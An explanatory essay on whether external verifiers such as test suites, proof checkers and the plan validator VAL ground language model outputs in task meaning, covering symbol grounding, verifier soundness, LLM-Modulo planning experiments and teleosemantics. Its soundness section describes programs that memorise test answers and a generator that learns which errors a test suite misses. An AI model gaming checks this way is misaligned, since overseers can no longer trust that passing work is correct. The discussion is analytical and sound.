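# Whether external verifiers can ground language model outputs in task meaning

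## What it means to ground an output in a task

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of human writing which tokens tend to follow which. This process can produce a valid proof or a working program, but it doesn't guarantee either. Engineers therefore often pair the model with an external verifier, a separate process that checks whether the text does what the task requires. The verifier may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a simulator or a second network that grades answers.

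Some researchers hold that a verifier with a rich enough model of the task connects the outputs to the task's meaning in a way the language model could not. Others hold that it only filters text whose meaning comes from people. The dispute is about "grounding", the relation that connects words or internal states to what they are about, and the worry behind it is older than language models.

### The dictionary problem

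Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, in what he called a merry-go-round. This is very hard but perhaps possible for a learner who already speaks another language, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts using their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for a learner with no language at all.

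A purely symbolic computer program, by definition, manipulates tokens under explicit rules that depend on the tokens' shapes and not their meanings. An onlooker can read meaning into the tokens, but that reading is "parasitic" on the meanings in the onlooker's head, as is the meaning of print in a book. Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a person answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding any of the messages. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system.

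Harnad rejected the quick reply that somebody need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. He thought it trivialised the problem, because picking out the right objects is most of what cognition has to do. In his own proposal, which starts from the senses, a system tells two horses apart by using internal analogues of the shapes they cast on the retina. A learned detector then keeps only the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" names whatever the detector picks out, and longer descriptions combine such names.

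Language models compute with vectors, long lists of numbers, where Harnad's programs had symbols. Training places words that occur in similar contexts near one another, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the shapes in a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the old difficulty returns all the same, since a carousel of numbers is no better connected to dogs or trees than a carousel of characters. They also found that people who discuss the matter use "grounding" for five different relations:

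- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as the word "Paris" connects to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to perceptions and movements represented in the same mind, as "football" connects to the sight of a pitch and the action of kicking.
- *Relational grounding* connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" and "male".
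- *Communicative grounding* is the work that speakers do to reach a common understanding, for instance by asking someone to repeat a garbled remark.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects language to a store of information, as when the medical program MYCIN matched a patient's symptoms against its rules about blood infections.

On their account, only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other four kinds connect them to further representations, which must themselves be connected to the world. This counts against Harnad's own solution too. Something has to make a mental picture of a horse a picture of a horse. If resemblance does this, then the grounding comes from resemblance, and the picture is just another representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception, for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license. Cojocariu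 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, holds that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

The question about verifiers also concerns referential grounding, provided "the world" includes whatever domain a task concerns, such as blocks on a table, bank accounts or integers. The exception for logical words helps a little with proof checkers, which handle many of them, but it doesn't help with a plan to load a truck.

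Epistemic grounding is the kind most easily confused with grounding in a task. A verifier checks an output against a set of tests, a theorem or a planning model, each of which is a small set of statements. An output that agrees with those statements is connected to more symbols. Whether it is also connected to the task depends on how the statements relate to the task, which is a separate question from how the output relates to the statements.

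### Two relations, and the parts of the system

The generator is the language model that proposes outputs. The task meaning is the set of conditions that the person setting the task intended an output to satisfy, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The specification is the explicit statement of the task that the verifier uses. Any verifier involves two relations, one between the output and the specification and one between the specification and the task meaning.

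Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1,2,3,2,4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A program can meet a precise statement of the first reading on every possible list and still be useless to someone who meant the second. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

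Machines can often check an output against a specification, but nobody has a comparable procedure for checking the specification against the task. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* explains why.

Only the user knows what they intended, so only the user can confirm that an output matches it. That 2025 paper treats this as a property of the problem that no design can remove.

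A test suite or proof checker returns a yes or a no, while a critic also reports what is wrong or suggests a change. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes planning systems that use "hard" and "soft" critics. Hard critics check correctness, for example by running a plan-validation program over a formal model of the domain, while soft critics comment on style and may be language models. Any guarantee the combined system has comes from the hard critics.

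A reward model is a trained network that scores outputs, either to choose among them or to train the generator. Some score only the final answer, and others score each step of the reasoning. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses "verifier" and "reward model" almost interchangeably. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward model is a verifier only if it scores every correct response above every incorrect one by some fixed margin, so that a suitable cut-off score for each prompt would separate them perfectly. The looser usage is more convenient because it leaves open how well a reward model separates correct responses from incorrect ones, which is what people want to find out for most tasks.

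### Sound, complete and partial

Suppose a program must return the second largest distinct value in a list. The task setter writes two tests, which require the program to return 2 for [1,2,3] and 4 for [9,4].

Suppose the generator outputs a program that sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second-to-last element. The sorted test lists are [1,2,3] and [4,9], so the program returns 2 and 4 and passes both tests. On [5,5,3], however, it sorts the list to [3,5,5] and returns 5. The correct answer is 3, because the distinct values are 5 and 3. The program's passing result is therefore a false positive.

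Let C be the set of outputs that are correct by the task meaning, and A the set that the verifier accepts. Then:

- The verifier is *sound* if A ⊆ C: everything it accepts is correct.
- The verifier is *complete* if C ⊆ A: it accepts everything that is correct.

The two tests form a complete verifier because any correct program passes them. The verifier is unsound, however, because the sorting program is in A but not in C. Neither property is much use alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

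Let S be the set of outputs that satisfy the specification. Running the two tests determines exactly which outputs are in S, so A = S and the checking is accurate. The fault is in the specification, because S contains other programs as well as all of C. A verifier is *partial* when its specification covers only part of the task meaning in this way, so that some wrong outputs pass.

Adding [5,5,3] as a third test would catch the sorting program, but not a program that stores the three expected answers and returns zero for every other list. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test is that 3 counts as prime. A program that checks whether its input equals 3 will pass. However many tests are added, a program can memorise the answers and still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out.

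Formal verification replaces the examples with a general statement. For the list task, it might require that the result occur in the list and that exactly one distinct value in the list exceed it. The sorting program now fails, because nothing in [5,5,3] exceeds 5. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against such statements for all permitted inputs. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification (A ⊆ S), assuming the checking software is correct.

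Verus is sound but not complete. By Rice's theorem, no general-purpose analysis of programs can be both, so Verus rejects some programs that meet their specifications, and programmers have to add annotations to help it prove them correct. Simpler verifiers can also reject correct answers. V and colleagues mention rule-based checks that fail to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer.

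Inferring A ⊆ C from A ⊆ S also requires S ⊆ C, meaning that every program that meets the specification is correct for the task. The proof tool cannot establish this. For example, the list [7,7] has no second largest distinct value. If the specification covers only lists with at least two distinct values, what a program does with [7,7] does not affect whether Verus accepts it. If the task setter expected an error message, some accepted programs are wrong. A claim of soundness should therefore state whether it is relative to the specification or to the task meaning. In the formal verification literature, "soundness" without a qualifier usually means only soundness relative to the specification.

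Soundness also concerns every output, including those designed to get past the check. For verifiers that use randomness, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim, even when the party offering the proof chooses its strategy adversarially. A test suite that catches most accidental mistakes may do much worse against a generator that has learned which errors the suite misses.

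The word "incomplete" is used in two nearly opposite senses. In logic, an incomplete verifier rejects some correct outputs. Many writers on software instead mean that the verifier's specification leaves something out, so wrong outputs pass. Wilf and colleagues use both senses in their paper. They call Verus incomplete in an appendix because it rejects acceptable programs, and they say in a figure caption that unit tests can be incomplete.

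The terms "sound" and "complete" can be confusing, as two recent examples use them in opposite ways for the same defect, a specification that admits wrong answers. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write formal specifications for a task about lists. The task was to return the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. The most common wrong specification, which appeared in 8 of 30 samples against 5 for the correct one, also allowed -1 when such an index exists. For [6,0,1,2,3], it accepts both -1 and the right answer, 1. Dai and colleagues call this specification complete but unsound. Lahiri discusses a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that every returned element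 occur in both lists, without repeats, so an empty list always satisfied it. Lahiri calls this specification sound but incomplete.

*SpecRL* (2026) follows Lahiri's convention but measures a specification against an existing program rather than against what anyone intended. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean that the system proposed every correct value. If an equation has the solutions 0 and 2 and the model offers only 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution but cannot reveal that 0 is missing. If the task was to find all the solutions, substitution is a partial verifier. It is safer to keep the logician's sense of "complete" and to use "partial" for a check that lets wrong outputs through because its specification covers too little.

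### Three questions that get confused

Someone who asks whether a verifier grounds a model's output may want to know any of three things.

Whether a single output satisfies the task depends only on whether it belongs to C. The sorting program does not belong to C, regardless of its test results or how it was produced.

Grounding can also be assessed by asking whether the whole system, generator and verifier together, tracks the task. One success is weak evidence that it does. Suppose the task setter now wants the second smallest value. If nobody rewrites the tests, the loop will keep selecting programs for the old request. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, similarly note that an agent that follows instructions may handle familiar combinations of words and fail on new ones. One of their agents did so in a simple grid world, even though it interpreted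 each symbol accurately on its own. They also ask the auditor to declare where the system ends. A component inside the boundary can count as the system's own, though a hand-built one earns only the weaker of their two grades of authenticity. A component that the auditor supplies for the evaluation belongs to the measuring instrument. A test suite could count as either, depending on whether it runs as part of the system or only grades it from outside.

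Harnad's question is whether the model's own words mean anything, and correct outputs do not answer it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the output of a random sentence generator has only the meaning readers give it. Similarly, if a flawless verifier filtered the output of a random program generator, every program that passed would be correct, but the generator's symbols would mean no more than they did before. Meaning does not guarantee correctness either. A representation can misrepresent, so a system whose words do refer to numbers may still wrongly return 5 for [5,5,3].

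Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that some language models' words are grounded, in part because of training on human feedback, while a well-known thought experiment about an octopus tapping a telegraph cable suggests the opposite. They claim only that internal states can be about things even if the system doesn't understand language or have a mind. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they ask whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module, or the whole loop over time when a model works with external tools and memory. If it belongs to the whole loop, a verifier inside that loop could be part of what gives the words their meaning, and the question of whether the model's words are grounded would have to be asked about the whole system.

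## The view that a sound external verifier supplies what the model lacks

The fullest case for external verifiers comes from research on automated planning, the part of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal from a given starting situation. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues make it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They regard a language model as a huge but unreliable memory of what people have written. It can suggest a plausible plan for almost anything, but it can't guarantee that the plan will succeed. A separate program with an explicit model of the task can provide that guarantee, wherever the plan came from.

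Proponents of this view say that a planner has to know which actions exist and what each one requires and changes. It also has to combine the actions so that no step spoils the conditions for a later one. They think language models are good at the first task and bad at the second, and that people miss the difference because they often ask for plans that nobody will execute literally, such as wedding plans. One of their arguments is that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token, while deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms can take arbitrarily long, so a model that immediately answers yes or no can't have worked out the answer.

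The verifier supplies an account of what the actions do. A language model produces "stack B on A" because the phrase is likely in its context, while a plan checker treats it as an operation that is possible only in certain states and leads to a specific new state.

### One pass through the loop

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block A sits on block B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. A formal model of the domain, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), lists the preconditions and effects of every action. Picking up a block, for instance, requires an empty hand and nothing on top of the block. The LLM-Modulo loop would then run as follows:

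1. *Candidate plan.* The language model reads the problem and proposes "pick up B, stack B on A".
2. *Translation.* Each critic needs the plan in its own format, such as PDDL or a timeline. A "reformulator", often the language model itself, does the conversion.
3. *Hard critics.* A program called VAL starts from the initial state, checks the preconditions of each action, applies its effects and finally checks the goal. Here it stops at the first action, because A is on top of B.
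4. *Soft critics.* These add any comments on style or on the user's preferences.
5. *Pooled feedback.* A controller combines the criticisms into one new prompt. The prompt may say only "try again", or it may name the first error, list every error or suggest a repair.
6. *Next guess.* The model proposes "unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, stack B on A". VAL accepts this plan, and the loop returns it.

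The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it. So as long as those critics are sound, its guarantee would hold even if a random plan generator replaced the model. A poor soft critic can waste guesses, but it can't make VAL accept a faulty plan.

Finding a plan depends on the model. If it never proposes a correct plan, the loop uses up its budget and returns nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this and suggest that the controller vary its prompts to draw candidate plans from different parts of the plan space.

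They also limit people's role in the loop. An expert helps build the domain model once per domain, and a user fills in missing details once per problem, but nobody re-prompts the model by hand until the plan is correct. A person who did so might be doing the planning without noticing, just as the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, unknowingly gave him the answers through their reactions.

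Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where an existing planning program can solve a problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computation than the loop. They argue for the loop because it can handle a wider range of problems. There may be no existing planner for a trip with a budget, a timetable and a wish for varied restaurants, but somebody can write a separate check for each requirement and combine the checks.

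### The experiments with GPT-4

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 planning problems in plain English, with the rules of the domain and one worked example, and checked its answers with the plan validator VAL. GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems and 14% of 200 Logistics problems, which involve moving packages by truck and plane. It averaged about 12% across all the domains. Of 50 people who each tried one of the Blocksworld problems, 39 found a valid plan.

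The researchers then took 50 problems from each domain that GPT-4 had failed, and let VAL report errors for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of the Logistics problems (70%), usually within three or four rounds. The later position paper cites these percentages as the performance of the loop, but they understate it because they exclude the problems GPT-4 had solved without feedback. If the 50 were typical failures, the loop would solve about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems.

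Travel planning was harder. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark of 180 requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. They turned the benchmark's own constraints into critics and allowed ten rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate fell to 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, 1.6% with only the hard constraints and 1.1% with only a format check. In those runs the loop guaranteed only that a plan satisfied the critics still in use, so the reduced set was a partial verifier.

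Later that year, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported a broader evaluation that added three scheduling tasks. GPT-4o's score rose from 3.4% to 40% on planning trips between cities and from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding meeting times. The paper describes every output of the system as "guaranteed correct", but this guarantees only that the output passes the system's critics, which were largely the benchmark's own scoring code.

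Two of the tasks show how a critic can check something other than what the task asks for. One asks for a schedule that meets as many friends as possible, but its critic, as the researchers describe it, checks only that each meeting is feasible, so it would pass a schedule that meets one friend when five were possible. In the calendar task, the benchmark originally compared each answer with a single reference solution, on the assumption that no other existed. Gundawar and colleagues changed that function because it rejects any other time that suits everyone.

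### Self-critique and outside checks

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model might be able to act as its own critic. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this with GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, 100 of each. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Another was graph colouring, in which the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. A correct checker for graph colouring needs only a short loop that looks at every connection.

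The table shows the share of problems solved. For the last column, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 15 times with no history or feedback, and the checker kept any correct answer.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound checker, yes or no | Sound checker, first error named | Sound checker, fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
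| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with changed names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on every task except ordinary Blocksworld. In graph colouring, accuracy fell because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It called 113 of 118 correct colourings wrong, so the loop usually discarded a correct colouring and went on to a worse one.

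The external checker helped on every task, but in graph colouring, telling GPT-4 which connection was at fault worked no better than asking again from scratch. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), an earlier study of the same problem, found much the same thing. The checker was useful there because it picked out correct guesses, but it gave GPT-4 no usable information about the graph.

In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, success reached 87% when feedback identified the first error, compared with 60% when it indicated only whether the answer was correct and 68% when the model made fresh guesses. These results don't support their general conclusion that the content of feedback matters little.

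The results also depend heavily on the generator, because even a perfect verifier can't produce a correct colouring if every guess is wrong. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of colouring each graph correctly on every attempt, 15 independent attempts would solve about 93% of the graphs. The actual figure was 40%, so the chance of a correct guess must have been close to zero for many of the graphs.

### The same blocks under other names

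In the last row of the table, the loop mostly failed even though the checker had complete information about the task. In "Mystery Blocksworld", "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". The successful plan from the earlier example becomes "feast A from B, succumb A, attack B, overcome B from A". The preconditions and effects are the same apart from their names, so VAL accepts the same plans once they are renamed, and the problems are no harder for an ordinary planning program.

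GPT-4 did much worse on the problems with misleading names, such as "attack" and "feast". Valmeekam and colleagues report that it solved 4% at the first attempt and that, with VAL's feedback, it solved only 5 of 50 problems it had failed. The misleading names may explain some of this, but GPT-4 solved only 2% at the first attempt when random strings replaced them. The researchers tested feedback only on the misleading version, so it is unclear how much the names reduced the benefit of feedback.

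Another of their experiments measured how useful GPT-4's failed plans were to LPG, a planning program that repairs a faulty plan step by step. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from an empty plan. With the changed names, it needed 16.1 steps starting from GPT-4's plan, slightly more than from an empty one.

The feedback had the same weakness as the problems because it was also in the new vocabulary. Stechly and colleagues give the example of a message saying that "succumb object a" is invalid because it requires a "pain" fact that isn't true. In ordinary words, the hand can't put down a block that it isn't holding. GPT-4 evidently benefited from such messages in ordinary words, but once the names had changed, fresh guesses worked just as well as feedback.

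VAL's model of the task reached GPT-4 only as text, and GPT-4 needed familiar words to use it. Kambhampati's group takes the result as evidence that GPT-4 was retrieving plans rather than working them out. The result also limits what the group can claim for the verifier. Any plan VAL accepted was correct under the domain model, whatever names were used. But the loop found plans in ordinary Blocksworld partly because of what people have written about blocks, hands and tables, and a verifier with flawless semantics couldn't make up for the lack of such writing.

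### Searching against an evaluator

Mathematics suits a verifier better, because a mathematical question often includes all the conditions an answer must meet. The LLM-Modulo paper describes FunSearch as closely related. In that system, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones go into later prompts. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, beating the previous record of 496.

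Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also combines language models with automated evaluators, and applies the method to a wider range of algorithms. It keeps a population of programs, uses the model to propose changes to them, scores the results and builds new programs from the best. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. The evolving programs are often search procedures, which the evaluator runs for a fixed time and scores by the best object each one finds.

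A score gives more information than VAL's yes or no, because it separates bad guesses from slightly less bad ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes code generation without a score as aimless. The model's weights don't change during the search, but the prompts do, since they contain the programs that scored well. So the evaluator influences what the model proposes next, even if it provides no explanations.

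*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the method to a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The aim is to place as many ones as possible without creating an all-ones block of a forbidden size, whose rows and columns needn't be adjacent. A program can check any proposed grid exactly, and a valid grid with k ones proves that the maximum is at least k. This check is enough to verify an improvement to the known lower bound, but not to verify that a grid reaches the maximum, because it can't show that no better grid exists.

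Later systems give the model more control over the search. AlphaEvolve's model only proposes candidates inside a loop that people designed, while in *AgentDiscover* (2026) an agent decides which past attempts to read and what to try next, and a verifier scores the results. Other systems use formal proof. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs and checks them by program, had solved nine open problems. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) report in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* that teams of agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

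These results are the best evidence for the view that a model's guesses plus a sound check can produce something neither could alone. They come from problems where, unlike in travel planning, the evaluator checks almost exactly the conditions people care about.

### Planning without a verifier in the loop

The premise about self-critique weakened first. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used models from October 2024. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the PDDL definition of the domain and told it to carry out VAL's procedure in text by taking each action in turn, looking up its preconditions, checking them and writing out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a vote among five critiques of each plan. With feedback from VAL itself, accuracy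 was 91.5%.

The gains from self-critique depended heavily on the instructions. On larger problems, the model scored about 56% without critique and 79.5% with self-critique and the full prompt. Its score fell to 74.4% without the domain definition and to 64.0% when the researchers also removed the numbered procedure. With no instruction to verify each action, it scored 57.5%, hardly better than with no critique. As Kambhampati's group said, GPT-4 does seem to have lacked an explicit model of the task and a systematic way of applying it, but a language model can apply both itself if the prompt includes them.

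Most of the remaining mistakes in self-critique were false positives, in which the model accepted incorrect plans, whereas in graph colouring GPT-4 had rejected correct answers. On the test set with three to seven blocks, accuracy was 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL's feedback. With the names changed, both reached about 37%, so the limit there was the model's poor guesses, and better checking would not have helped.

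Later results also contradicted the premise that language models can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its current version includes models from 2026. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, while the 2023 experiments used at most five. The models received the PDDL files, two examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had no tools, and VAL checked their plans afterwards. The comparison includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one of the competition's tracks.

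| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the names still lowers every capable model's performance, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the loss is only about 6%. Memory could partly explain why the loss is so small. In four of the eight domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model's reasoning text often showed that it had recognised the disguised domain from its structure. In the other four, it never did so, but it still solved 134 problems under random names, compared with 141 under ordinary ones, so recognition can't account for most of its success. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that Gemini 3 Pro's plans for Blocksworld and a related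 graph problem were close to the shortest possible, and that its performance stayed high when the researchers disguised the domain.

The argument from computation time no longer has much force either, because it applies to immediate answers and reasoning models write a great deal before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, saying that asking for intermediate text changes the nature of the original prompt. Even if it does, the resulting system still plans.

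Conventional planners keep some advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, against 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such planners often need only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for valid plans, and they say conventional planners remain decisively ahead when the task demands the shortest plan.

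The claim that guarantees come from the verifier still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds of the problems, but nothing in its output certifies which of its plans are valid. Corrêa and colleagues state that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete, and they relied on VAL to discard the failures. The loop's results also still depend on the generator, which is why the same loop helps some models much more than others.

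*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) shows how wide that difference has become. On four sets of problems from the Arizona State group's PlanBench benchmark, a formal planning pipeline raised GPT-5.4's score to 100% on three sets and above 90% on the fourth, far better than the model did alone. Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% with or without the pipeline, even though two of the sets had disguised names. For such a model, formal checking hardly changes how often the answer is right. It is useful because it lets a user rely on a particular plan without trusting the language model, provided the domain model is correct.

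Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) explain this progress by the role of verifiers in training. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, they describe training reasoning models on automatically checked answers as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". On this account, a model that plans unaided has already been helped by a verifier during training. They still advise anyone who needs to trust a solution to have it checked, however convincing the text that precedes it.

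## The view that feedback in training gives the model's own outputs meaning

Training on feedback changes a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, so its effects remain after the checker is removed, whereas VAL's feedback in the planning loop leaves GPT-4's parameters unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on feedback can give a model's internal states and outputs a meaning that doesn't depend on any reader.

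In the final version of their argument, published in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying information about it. Both conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function.

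### Content from function

David Papineau's essay *Teleosemantics* introduces the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. On the teleosemantic account, the first call is about leopards because running up a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is near. The call's content depends on the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to it (its "consumers"), not on the thoughts of the monkey that makes it (its "producer").

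Here, a thing's "function" is the effect it was selected for in the past. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the selection may be natural selection or some similar process. Many versions of the theory count learning within one animal's lifetime, which lets the theory apply to a trained network.

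The theory includes functions to account for the fact that representations can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Some optical illusions, however, make edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex respond where there is no edge. This response counts as an error because evolution kept these cells for detecting edges.

### The argument, step by step

The first condition is the easier one for a language model to meet. People write about things they have seen, used or heard of, and their text carries traces of those things. Even word order can carry these traces, as in "veni, vidi, vici", which lists events in the order they happened. A model trained on the text is therefore causally connected to the world through the people who wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can talk about it only because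 others told them about it. They concede that a model, unlike people, depends completely on such indirect links.

The second condition is harder because of what language models learn to do. Their *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and only the text decides whether a prediction succeeds. If a training document wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right prediction. An *ultimate* function is a broader goal that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly, and by that standard "Sydney" is an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière need some part of training to supply an ultimate function of this kind. Their main candidate is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare the model's answers. They describe a simplified case:

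1. Judges see pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods.
2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
3. Some internal states help to produce preferred answers because they carry information about the relevant facts. Training reinforces them for that reason.
4. Carrying this information is therefore their function, and when they fail to carry it they misrepresent the facts.
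5. The outputs that these states help to cause are about the same facts.

The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that often invents things can still have grounded states, just as a faulty heart still has the function of pumping. But the argument applies only to subjects on which the judges actually rewarded accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. The researchers found that the network's internal states encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square in this encoding, the network's predictions changed to moves that suited the altered board. Tracking the board had helped the network predict legal moves, so on the teleosemantic account,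 the function of those states is to track the board. Ordinary text has few rules this strict, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the result to hold only in limited domains.

On their account, whether a model's states represent anything depends on its training history. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to exactly match those of a trained one. It would write the same sentences, but they hold that its states would represent nothing until some training had given them functions. Many people will find this hard to accept, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that AI content need not rest on functions derived from a causal history.

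Another doubt is whether training is selection at all. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says the crucial difference from evolution is that mutations are random, while training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces error. However, a state's function depends on why the state persisted, and a directed change can persist because it helped, just as a random one can.

### From human judges to automatic checks

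Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss human feedback, games and robots, but not training against proof checkers or unit tests. Applying their argument to such checks goes beyond what they claim, though their remarks on robots suggest how it could be done.

In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions and a robot carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. By the same reasoning, attaching VAL to GPT-4 in the planning loop doesn't change what GPT-4's word "block" refers to.

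They take a different view of a robot-control model such as RT-2, which learns to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve physical goals. Its training favours internal states that carry information about the objects the robot must handle. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) resembles the RT-2 case. The model writes many answers, a program checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. If the argument from human feedback works, states that help to produce accepted answers should also acquire functions, and those functions depend on the check.

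The simplest case is a game with fixed rules. If a program rewards a model for every legal Othello move and nothing else, then an internal state that helps the model make legal moves by tracking the board has the function of tracking the board. The program's standard of legality isn't open to dispute, because the rules define which moves are legal.

When the reward comes from unit tests, it depends on what happens when a computer runs the program. Running a program is a physical event, so the causal condition is easy to meet. Suppose a model has an internal state that predicts whether a loop will stop, and training kept that state because such predictions led to passing programs. On this view, the state would be about the behaviour of programs.

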